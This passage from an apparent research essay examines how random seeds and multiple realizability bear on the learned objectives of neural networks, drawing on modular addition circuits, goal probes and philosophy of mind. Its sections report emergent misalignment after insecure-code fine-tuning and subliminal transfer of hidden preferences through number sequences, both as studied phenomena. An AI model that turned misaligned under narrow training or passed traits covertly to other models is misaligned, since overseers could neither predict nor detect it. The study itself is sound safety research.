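D'Amour and colleagues found variation between random seeds in every application they studied. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but on heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They also trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The finished models did about equally well at the task but relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees. In one model, the similarity between "a woman is walking" and "a [profession] is walking" closely tracked the share of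 women in that profession, while in another the relationship was much weaker.

Their image classifiers also provide some evidence that describing how runs differ would take at least several numbers. If one number were enough, a network that performed well on one kind of image damage would tend to perform well on the others. But the correlations between performance on different kinds of damage were weak, and with 50 runs, none was distinguishable from zero.

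### Runs that fall into two groups

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the differences between McCoy's networks in their weights. For two networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, they measured the loss $L$ on ordinary MNLI examples along the straight line between them. The height of the barrier on that line is

$$B=\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\alpha L(\theta_1)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Big].$$

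If $B$ is close to zero, the two networks share a basin, a connected region of low loss. Juneja and colleagues grouped the networks by the highest barrier on any part of the line between them and found two clusters. Networks in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Those in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, though they tended to rely on a different faulty shortcut that uses it. The clusters, which were found from the loss on ordinary examples, therefore predicted how a network would handle unusual ones. The researchers also tried to match up the neurons of different runs, in case the clusters differed only in how the neurons were numbered. The best match they found left every neuron in its place, so numbering probably doesn't explain the clusters.

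Networks near the border between the clusters behave a little like those on the other side, so the split is not perfectly sharp. A small artificial task, turning statements into questions, produces a cleaner split. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," the correct rule finds the main verb and produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule moves whichever auxiliary verb comes first and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules give the same result on every question used in training.

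Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models on this task with 50 seeds for each mixture of data. Every model scored 100% on ordinary test questions. Every run whose behaviour had stabilized scored either 100% or 0% on sentences where the two rules give different answers.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same two peaks with 80 seeds per mixture, and also in a pretrained model. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, and set the last attention layer and the output layer of each copy to different random values. They then continued training each copy on news text with 10% multiple-choice exam questions mixed in. One group of copies relearned how to answer in the required format, and the other stayed near 0% on the exam questions. The training loss had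 a single smooth peak across the same runs. The exam results still formed two groups when the researchers used a continuous measure of loss instead of marking answers right or wrong, so the marking scheme did not create the split.

### What two peaks imply

Small random differences between runs decided which rule each network learned. Once a run on the grammar task has settled, though, knowing which of the two rules it uses is enough to predict which verb it will move in every test sentence. The learned rule can therefore be macroscopic even though microscopic differences determined which one the network learned. In this respect the run resembles the cooled magnet and the two-teacher student after its symmetry breaks.

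The extreme scores matter for this argument because two runs that both score 100% must agree on every test sentence, which leaves no difference in their answers for further detail about the weights to explain. Two BERT networks that both score 33% on HANS may fail on different sentences, in which case the score is a poor summary.

Evidence for microscopic dependence would have to come from two runs in the same peak of the histogram, which share a label such as "uses the correct rule" but behave differently on further inputs in ways that matter to people. A histogram with one number per run can neither show this nor rule it out. The experimenters designed their test sentences to separate two rules they already had in mind, and two runs at 100% might disagree about a construction that nobody tested. The one-bit description also fails for some of Qin's runs, which never settled on a rule. Their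 accuracy on the separating sentences kept swinging during training while their ordinary accuracy stayed perfect, so what the finished network did depended on when training stopped.

Because the results have two peaks, a theory can at best predict the probability of each outcome from the recipe. The mean over runs doesn't show whether there are two peaks. In one of Zhao's experiments, the three-layer models clustered around 70% on the separating sentences because they had learned neither rule properly. The mean would be the same if 70% of the models always used the correct rule and 30% never did.

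A network's final strategy becomes easier to predict once training is under way. Juneja and colleagues followed networks during fine-tuning on a second task, recognizing duplicate questions. Networks near the border between clusters sometimes drifted towards the cluster that generalized better, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. An observer could therefore often tell well before the end of training which strategy a network would finish with, even though the training recipe had not determined it.

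A small number of runs can miss a second objective. If a recipe produces one in 30% of cases, three runs will all miss it with probability $0.7^3$, or about 34%. If fifty runs all agree, the alternative is unlikely to occur more than about 6% of the time, since $0.94^{50}$ is less than 0.05. Most studies of current language models use two to five runs per recipe, which is enough to detect a large spread but not to establish whether the distribution has two peaks.

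### Seeds in current language models

Emergent misalignment is the behaviour closest to an objective in recent work on seeds. It occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, with two seeds each, and had another model rate their completions of 240 neutral sentence openings from 0 to 10. The difference between the secure-code and insecure-code versions was statistically significant on both seeds in only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and on one seed in three more.

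The measured effects vary less between seeds than this suggests. For Llama-3.1-70B, training on insecure code lowered the rating by 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second counted as significant. In all five models, the effect had the same sign with both seeds. The seed changed how strong the misalignment was, but two runs can't show whether the outcomes fall into separate groups. The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. The last checkpoint of Qwen3-235B without significant misalignment came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. Stopping at step 20 would probably have produced an acceptable model in the first run and a misaligned one in the second.

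In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in a narrow fine-tuning task, looking for runs that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned in general. They found no strong examples. This suggests that this training setup tends to produce one outcome, although schedules they didn't try could give different results. They could also predict alignment scores on individual questions from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, so part of the outcome was already present in the starting model.

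Reinforcement learning gives more mixed results. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with a reward for accuracy and three times with a reward for faithfulness, then measured the "dependence gap", which reflects how far the model's actions depend on its reasoning. The accuracy reward gave gaps of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant against that run's own controls, so a researcher with only one run could have confidently reported either sign. The faithfulness reward gave three positive gaps, between +0.063 and +0.110. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models to write code, models failed in the same way across seeds. Stricter filtering of the tests that determined the reward led to more programs that exceeded their resource limits, in every run and at both model sizes.

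These results may mean that behaviour repeats when training directly constrains it and varies when training leaves it open. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights using three seeds, and its results partly fit this explanation. All three models wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek, and at similar length. But the average scores of two of them differed by 7.5 points, while the largest effect of any change to the data or recipe was 6.3 points. The share of answers missing the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, which fits the explanation poorly because the models had explicit instructions to write that line.

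### The effect of model size

For some quantities, the spread between seeds shrinks as models grow. If it shrank steadily, large models would come closer to the self-averaging of the solvable theories. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the standard deviation of the coding score was about 0.7 to 1 point for models with 7 billion weights and at most about half a point for those with 32 billion. In the exam experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B showed no split on the mixture that had produced one in the smaller model. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel compared the next-word probabilities of separately trained models in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. After an earlier period of divergence, larger models became more alike again late in training, but the smallest never did.

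For other quantities, the spread between runs grows with model size. Three-layer models trained on the grammar data all scored around 70%, but six-layer models trained on the same data split, with most scoring 100% and some 0%. The larger models could apply a rule consistently, but they differed in which rule they applied. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) also reports a wider spread for the larger of two BERT models. Over 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each, the standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, after correcting for which examples happened to be in the test set.

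D'Amour and colleagues compared their ResNet-50 classifiers with BiT, a larger image model trained on far more data. The spread on pixelated images fell from 2.4 to 0.8 points, but on images with altered contrast it rose from 0.8 to 1.9. The comparison favors BiT because its 30 runs all started from one pretrained model, while every ResNet-50 started from scratch. Nearly all studies of large language models have the same limitation, because hardly anyone can afford to repeat the pretraining. Tong et al. (2026), in *SeedPrints*, can identify which seed a language model came from even after prolonged training. The random start therefore leaves a lasting trace, though that trace need not affect anything the model pursues.

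Larger models seem to learn more reliably what every successful run has to learn. It is much less clear whether their runs also agree more often when two rules fit the data equally well. The grammar experiment suggests that as capability increases, runs can go from loosely mixing the two rules to splitting sharply between them.

### Can richer data remove the ambiguity?

McCoy and colleagues suggested reducing the variation they found by using either models with stronger built-in preferences or training sets that cover more linguistic phenomena. Broader coverage would leave fewer wrong rules that fit the data. Most of the evidence since then concerns broader training sets.

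The clearest support comes from Qin and colleagues. They kept the ambiguous questions in the training data the same and changed the data for a second task, in which the model repeats a statement. When none of the statements had a clause embedded in the middle, such as "that unlock the cabinet" in "the keys that unlock the cabinet are here", none of the 50 runs learned the correct rule for questions. When all of them had such a clause, the runs strongly favoured the correct rule. The data for the second task therefore affected which rule the models learned for questions, a choice the questions themselves left open. The models also memorized patterns when the data had few distinct sentence structures, and committed to a general rule when it had many.

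*No Safe Dose* (2026) found a similar contrast in image generation. It trained five copies of an image generator on data with 1.21% unsafe images and five on data with none. The training seed accounted for 6% of the variation in how often the first group produced unsafe images, and for 55% in the second group, which also had more total variation. The groups' average rates still differed clearly, so the data predicted which group would produce unsafe images more often.

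BERT's successor RoBERTa may be another example. According to the Alignment Forum post *Speculative inferences about path dependence*, an appendix by Juneja and colleagues shows that fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa do not separate into basins as BERT's do. The post gives the main difference between the models as RoBERTa's much longer pretraining on more data. If so, broad pretraining can determine what the fine-tuning data leave open.

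But a partial improvement in the data can make the outcome less predictable. In the exam experiment with the smaller Qwen model, nearly all runs failed when 5% of the data were exam questions, the runs split at 10%, and all of them learned the format above 20%. In the grammar experiment, raising the share of helpful sentences to 10% changed the results from consistent failure to a mixture of success and failure. Even when all the added sentences were helpful, Zhao and colleagues found some runs with the wrong rule, and they suspect that the sentences lacked variety. Settings other than data can also make the outcome unpredictable. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) trained models on preferences between answers. The seed had the largest effect on a logic test at one setting of the training strength, where the same recipe could improve the model's logic or damage it.

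Runs with different seeds can also agree by all failing to learn the correct rule, as all 50 of Qin's runs without embedded clauses did. To choose data that favour the intended rule, you need to know the rival rule and which examples count against it. For English questions, linguists had worked this out decades before anyone trained the models.

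## Can networks with different internals have the same objective?

Networks trained from different seeds often end up following the same rule, but they need not follow it in the same way. Renumbering hidden units already meets the first of the four conditions for a macroscopic objective, that many weight settings share one value, but only in a trivial sense. Other changes to the weights are just as trivial. Take a hidden layer of $n$ units, with incoming weights $w_j$, outgoing weights $v_j$ and an activation function $\phi$:

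$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x).$$

A layer of 10 units has $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ equivalent orderings. If $\phi(-z)=-\phi(z)$, as with the hyperbolic tangent, we can also flip the signs of both $w_j$ and $v_j$ for any unit, which raises the count to about 3.7 billion. Many networks use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, we can multiply $w_j$ by any positive number and divide $v_j$ by the same number, so the number of equivalent weight settings is infinite.

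All these weight settings compute the same function by the same mechanism. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for cases where different mechanisms produce the same higher-level property, and they disagree about what follows from it.

### Two ways to add on a circle

The best-studied example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to compute $a+b$ modulo 59 and found that the networks used at least two algorithms.

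Earlier researchers had described the Clock. The network places each number $t$ on a circle at the angle $wt$, where $w=2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$, then adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 lies at 300° and 3 at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. To add angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other. It can do this with attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different positions in their input.

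The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling this angle again gives 30°. (Sometimes the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre, but doubling the angle removes the difference.) This requires only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. The two algorithms give each candidate answer $c$ these scores:

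$$Q_{\rm Clock}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\rm Pizza}=\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

Both scores are highest at the correct answer. The Pizza's extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is small when the two inputs are almost opposite each other. For the worst pairs it is about 0.027, so the correct answer's score is nearly 40 times smaller than when $a=b$. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$.

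Zhong and colleagues found both algorithms in networks with perfect accuracy, but the networks behave differently when parts of their representation of the numbers are removed. With only the three main circles left, their example Clock network still got every answer right, while their Pizza network fell to 91.4%. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% right and failed at particular values of $a-b$, as the formula predicts.

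Architecture strongly affects which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention mechanism the network could use, and found a fairly sharp boundary between mostly Pizza and mostly Clock solutions. Some networks probably combine the two algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task placed the numbers on circles, and Zhong and colleagues did not fully work out how the others solved it.

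Modular addition therefore meets the first condition nontrivially, but it's an easy case because it has only $59^2=3{,}481$ possible inputs, and two networks with perfect accuracy agree on all of them. No set of tests covers everything that an agent in the real world may encounter.

### Counting the algorithms

The Clock and the Pizza may be versions of a single algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that a whole number below 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the numbers that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is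 10.

Neurons in these networks respond to numbers in waves of a certain frequency, so each one is active for a group of candidate answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. One such group leaves many candidates, but groups from a few different frequencies have only one answer in common. With $m$ frequencies $f_1,\dots,f_m$ and modulus $n$, a simplified network gives candidate $k$ the score

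$$h(k)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi f_\ell}{n}(k-a-b)\Big).$$

The correct answer scores $m$. A wrong answer comes close only if nearly all the cosines are near 1, and the probability of that falls exponentially as $m$ grows. The number of frequencies a network needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of $n$. By the paper's bound, five randomly chosen frequencies are enough to keep every wrong answer at least 10% below the correct one with 90% probability when $n=59$, and seven are enough when $n=590$.

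McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically, as predicted. In many networks, they could replace neurons with fitted waves without losing any accuracy. First-layer neurons from Clock and Pizza networks also looked alike once the researchers renumbered the inputs to give all the waves the same frequency. Some neurons in deeper transformer layers need a more complicated formula. The researchers also can't explain why networks with a single hidden layer and fixed input codes learn about $n/2$ frequencies, far more than the logarithmic prediction.

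McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph. One programmer may implement it with a linked list and another with a queue, and the compiled machine code can look very different. The number of ways to carry out the same computation therefore depends on how finely we distinguish them. Infinitely many networks with different weights add correctly modulo 59. Grouped by algorithm, they include at least the Clock, the Pizza, hybrids and the non-circular methods. McCracken and colleagues' more abstract description counts the Clock and the Pizza as one algorithm.

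The description "adds modulo 59" applies to all of these networks and is enough to predict every answer. The abstract algorithm also predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus. We need to know whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza to predict which sums will fail after someone removes a circle. Similarly, a coarse label for a learned objective may be enough to predict what an undamaged agent does, but not how it will respond to edits or further training.

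Other tasks also have several solutions. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many components carry the relevant information in networks that perform equally well. They replaced the activity of a set of components with the activity produced by a different input, then checked whether the output changed accordingly. They defined circuit size as the number of components in the smallest set for which this works in more than a chosen share of cases. They trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. At a 90% threshold, the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Circuit size changed during training in ten of the 30 networks while accuracy stayed the same.

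He and colleagues found similar differences in GPT-2-type language models on a grammatical task. At a threshold of 90%, five models that differed only in their seed each needed two attention heads. At 95%, some needed two and others three. So whether these models have circuits of the same size depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

### Many explanations of one network

These comparisons assume that each network has only one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

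They first searched all possible circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that matched its activity. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500. They also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 placements that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm.

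As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts cover explanations for one set of weights, so they don't show how many networks share an objective. Many of the circuits must also overlap heavily, which makes the counts a little less alarming. But choosing the simplest circuit did not solve the problem in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

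All 85 circuits compute XOR, so we can know what this network does without knowing which explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues accept that this may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Not knowing the right explanation is a bigger problem for people who hope to use the mechanism to predict what an agent will do in untested situations, because explanations that match on all the tested inputs could imply different behaviour on others. The researchers didn't measure how often this happens, and large language models may differ from their toy networks.

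### Can a probe read the task from the weights?

If one objective has many realizations, it may be hard to recognize in a list of weights. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks. In both tasks the network had to separate two clouds of random points, and each task had its own pair of clouds. They then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. They conclude that "goals are not directly encoded", and that each goal has so many realizations that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. (They also doubt that behavioural tests can measure goals objectively.)

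The conclusion is too strong. The weights determine the function, so anyone who has them can run the network on points from both tasks and see which task it solves. Unless the same boundary solves both, the weights contain the answer, and the probes failed to extract it.

A network with one input $x$, one hidden unit and two weights, $w$ and $v$, shows how this can happen. It outputs $vwx$, and its goal is either to match the sign of $x$ or to output the opposite sign. The weights $(w,v)=(2,3)$ and $(-2,-3)$ both give $6x$, while $(2,-3)$ and $(-2,3)$ both give $-6x$. For either goal, each weight averages zero across the two networks. No straight line separates the two pairs, so a linear probe on the weights cannot classify all four networks correctly, although the sign of $vw$ always gives the goal.

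The same method works for linear networks with more layers. Multiplying the weight matrices together gives a single set of numbers that doesn't change when we reorder the hidden units or flip their signs. Using this product as the input would make the probe's task much easier. A non-linear probe could in principle learn to multiply the matrices, but a layer of ten linear units has at least 3.7 billion equivalent forms, and the probe was given at most 1,000 networks. It's unclear how much of the failure this explains, because Rajcic and Søgaard describe their networks only as linear and feed-forward, and a network without a hidden layer wouldn't have these equivalent forms. They acknowledge that the choice of probe could be responsible, but think there is a deeper reason, since both kinds of probe failed.

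The experiment is good evidence that we shouldn't expect an ordinary probe to find goals in the raw weights of networks it hasn't seen. It is much weaker evidence about activations, the values that a network's units take on a particular input. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that moves a mouse through mazes containing cheese. It identifies 11 channels, or groups of units, that track where the cheese is, and shows that changing a single activation can alter which goal the network pursues. So something closely related to a goal can be located inside a network, although the same channels may have other functions in a network trained from a different seed.

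Outputs don't have this problem, because the training task fixes what each output unit stands for. The output for "cat" means "cat" in every language model that has that word in its vocabulary.

### A preference that passes through numbers

A model's outputs can nevertheless carry information that depends on its particular internals. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. In some cases, the student then says "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. In Cloud and colleagues'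 experiments, this worked when the teacher and student shared a base model and mostly failed otherwise.

Their theoretical explanation relies on the shared starting point. In simplified form, suppose that the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has moved a little from there, to $\theta_0+\Delta$. On any input, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each output depends on each weight. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

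$$\delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher in weight space whenever their outputs differ, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. The argument doesn't show how strong the preference will become. It also fails if the student starts from different weights, because adding $\Delta$ to those weights has a different effect on the network's behaviour, just as it would if the hidden units had been reordered.

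Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a more specific mechanism. The instruction to love cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student barely picked up the preference. The vector makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes the numbers it writes, but its effect on numbers is specific to the model. Adding OLMo's own vectors for various traits to OLMo made it worse at predicting the numbers that another model, Qwen, had written under the influence of the same traits.

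This suggests that a trait like "prefers cats" can be the same in two models while its side effects on unrelated output differ. But the difference isn't absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the experiment with small models whose starting weights and training data they could compare. They counted how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and measured how large the increase was in those cases.

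| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, but it is far stronger within one model. The random starting weights only partly explain why the code is specific to a model. In the second row, two models that began with identical weights but saw their data in different orders transferred much less than a model did to its own copy. In OLMo, a second family of models, sharing the starting weights gave no clear advantage over sharing only the training data.

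Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage. This is probably because the probabilities include those for animal names, which mean the same in every model. In a variant that used only the teacher's top-ranked words, removing animal names from the training signal eliminated almost all the transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one, but some transfer remained in students from the teacher's own base model.

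An ability can pass from teacher to student in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained students on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model as the teacher got better at counting letters. A student from a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Two objections limit what these experiments show about objectives. Nief and colleagues found that the learned preference often depends on the exact prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from its training, but in only 12.9% without that prompt. They also found no effect when they trained all of the student's weights rather than a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did find one in a smaller model. The more basic objection, raised in *Subliminal Learning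 Crosses Modalities* (2026), is that the experiments can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference from one that is merely more likely to mention the animal, because the teachers always liked the animal.

Even so, the results bear on the condition that once we know a summary of the objective, further detail shouldn't improve our predictions. Two models may both prefer cats and give the same answers to every question about animals, yet write slightly different numbers. For most purposes we can ignore these differences, just as we ignore individual spins in a magnet. But if we train another model on those numbers, the label "prefers cats" isn't enough to predict whether the new model will acquire the preference. We also need to know which model wrote the numbers and which one is learning from them.

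## If many mechanisms realize one objective, does the objective explain anything by itself?

"The agent ran past the coin because it was heading right" explains behaviour by an objective. Someone with the agent's weights could instead calculate each action from the pixels, without mentioning a goal. If different networks can pursue the same objective by different mechanisms, perhaps only the explanation by objective covers all of them. Or perhaps "heading right" is just a convenient name for a mixed collection of mechanisms, and only the mechanisms explain the behaviour. Philosophers of mind have argued over the same choice since the 1960s, asking whether pains and beliefs explain behaviour or only the brain mechanisms behind them do.

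### The argument for autonomy

Some philosophers held that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that pain would then have to correspond to one physical-chemical state in every creature that can feel it, from humans to octopuses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* summarizes his argument, distinct physical kinds can realize the same mental kind, so that mental kind can't be identical to any one of them.

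Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences in 1974. He accepted that every event psychologists or economists study is a physical event, but denied that their categories match the categories of physics. To derive a psychological law such as "$M$ leads to $R$" from physics, you need a bridge law that equates $M$ with something physical. If several physical kinds realize $M$, the best available bridge is

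$$M \leftrightarrow P_1 \text{ or } P_2 \text{ or } P_3 \text{ or}\ \dots$$

Fodor thought such a list was very unlikely to appear in any law of physics. Psychology would then have its own laws, and this is what he meant by calling higher-level sciences autonomous.

In a 1984 example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, a pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows what he is trying to do can predict that he will dial another 1. A description of his neurons and muscles connects one way of learning the emergency number with one way of noticing an accident and one series of finger movements, so it misses the generalization that covers everyone who wants to call for help.

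Multiple realizability doesn't rule out reduction, though. Temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, but something else in a plasma, and a vacuum can have a temperature too. Even in a single volume of gas, many arrangements of the molecules have the same temperature. Physicists still treat thermodynamics as a textbook case of successful reduction to the motion of molecules. If learned objectives resemble temperature, we could use them without knowing the weights and also use the weights to explain why they work.

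### Kim's dilemma

Jaegwon Kim granted that many mechanisms realize each mental state but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Fodor's. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, compares pain to jade, which is the name of two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. If geologists examined millions of pieces of jade, all green, and then discovered that every piece was jadeite, they would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about the color of nephrite. "Jade is green" would therefore not be well confirmed.

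Kim argues that a law has to be projectible, meaning that the cases observed so far support a prediction about the next one. Without this requirement, every green emerald would also support "everything that is an emerald or a raven is green", which implies that ravens are green. A kind with two parts can still support projectible laws if the parts are similar, as with African emeralds and all other emeralds, but not if they differ in ways that matter for the prediction.

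Suppose psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. If this happens because of how human brains are wired, the finding gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians with very different wiring. So either the physical states that realize pain have something in common that explains the law, in which case psychology depends on that physical basis, or they are diverse, and we have no reason to expect one law to hold for all of them. Kim concludes that in the second case, psychology breaks up into separate theories for separate physical structures.

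Other philosophers have made the worry more specific. Lawrence Shapiro argued that when mechanisms differ greatly, the only laws they share are trivial ones, such as "all mousetraps can catch mice." Colin Klein pointed out that few discoveries about brittle steel hold for brittle glass.

### Does evidence about one network carry over to another?

We can replace pain with "seeks X". Suppose researchers have tested 100 networks that seek X by mechanism A, and all of them stopped when a user told them to. The next network also seeks X, but by mechanism B.

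If both mechanisms have the same unknown probability of stopping, and every value of it was equally plausible at the start, then after a hundred successes the probability that the next network stops is $101/102$, or about 99%. If each mechanism has its own probability, unrelated to the other's, the tests of mechanism A give no information about mechanism B, whose estimate stays at 50%. The estimate for a network equally likely to use either mechanism is then about 75%. The hundred successes are therefore strong evidence about networks that seek X in the first case, but only about mechanism A in the second, and the label doesn't determine which case holds.

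Findings about the answers Clock networks give also apply to Pizza networks, and vice versa, but findings about how one kind responds to damage do not apply to the other.

For trained networks, Kim's question of why diverse mechanisms should obey one law has a partial answer. Training selects mechanisms by their outputs, so any two that score well will behave similarly on the training inputs, however they work. Mousetraps of different designs all catch mice for much the same reason. But selection guarantees agreement only on inputs like those in training. We need a further reason to expect networks with the same objective to agree on other inputs. They might share a mechanism, or there might be an explanation of the kind that the philosopher Robert Batterman takes from physics, which shows why most microscopic details don't affect the large-scale behavior.

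Kim's alternative is local reduction, which gives each type of structure its own theory. For networks, this might mean studying what "seeks X" consists of in each architecture or family of models. That could work well within a family, but researchers would have to collect much of the evidence again for each new family.

### If the weights suffice, what does the objective cause?

Kim's second argument would apply even if only one network had the objective. It starts from the observation that causes act through only some of their properties. In *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, Crane gives the example of a red-hot poker, which burns your hand because of its heat and not its colour. If an objective explains an action, it should presumably be a property that helps cause the action, as the heat helps cause the burn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes a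 widespread belief that psychological explanation depends on mental causation, since beliefs and desires couldn't explain behaviour they had no effect on.

Applied to a neural network, the standard version of Kim's exclusion argument has five premises.

1. The objective depends entirely on the network's internals. Two networks with identical weights and activations have the same objective.
2. The objective is not identical to those weights and activations, because others could realize it.
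3. Given the input, the weights and activations are sufficient for the output.
4. If one cause is sufficient for an effect, nothing distinct from it also causes the effect at that time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two bullets hit a victim's heart at once.
5. Objectives and weights are not like the two bullets. They don't independently bring about the same output.

It follows that the objective doesn't cause the output. Philosophers have to argue for the sufficiency premise for brains, but it is plainly true for networks, because anyone who has the weights can compute the output, or the probabilities of the possible outputs, without identifying the network's objective.

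One response is to reject the second premise and say that seeking X, in this particular network, is identical to a certain pattern of weights and activations. The objective then causes whatever the pattern causes. But a network with a different mechanism has a different property under the same label, so the problem with jade returns.

The argument may also rule out too much. The same network can run on different chips, which encode its activations in different voltages. The voltages suffice for everything the chip does, so by the same reasoning activations don't cause anything either. Kim said his argument doesn't extend to every higher level, because large objects have causal powers that their parts lack. But an activation and the voltages that encode it belong to the same chip, so his reply doesn't seem to apply to activations.

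Most replies target the fourth premise, the exclusion principle.

### The pigeon and the scarlet chip

Stephen Yablo replied in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things of any shade. She pecks at a scarlet chip. The chip's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, so by the exclusion principle its being red would have had no effect. Yet the natural explanation is that she pecked because it was red.

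Red and scarlet can both be causally relevant, because being scarlet is a way of being red. Menzies summarizes the point in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation* by saying that a general property doesn't lose its causal influence to its more specific versions. Yablo adds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more. "Scarlet" is too specific, since Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson chip, and "coloured" is too general, since she ignores blue ones. In the same way, the exact weights of the CoinRun agent are far too specific to explain why it ended up at the right-hand wall.

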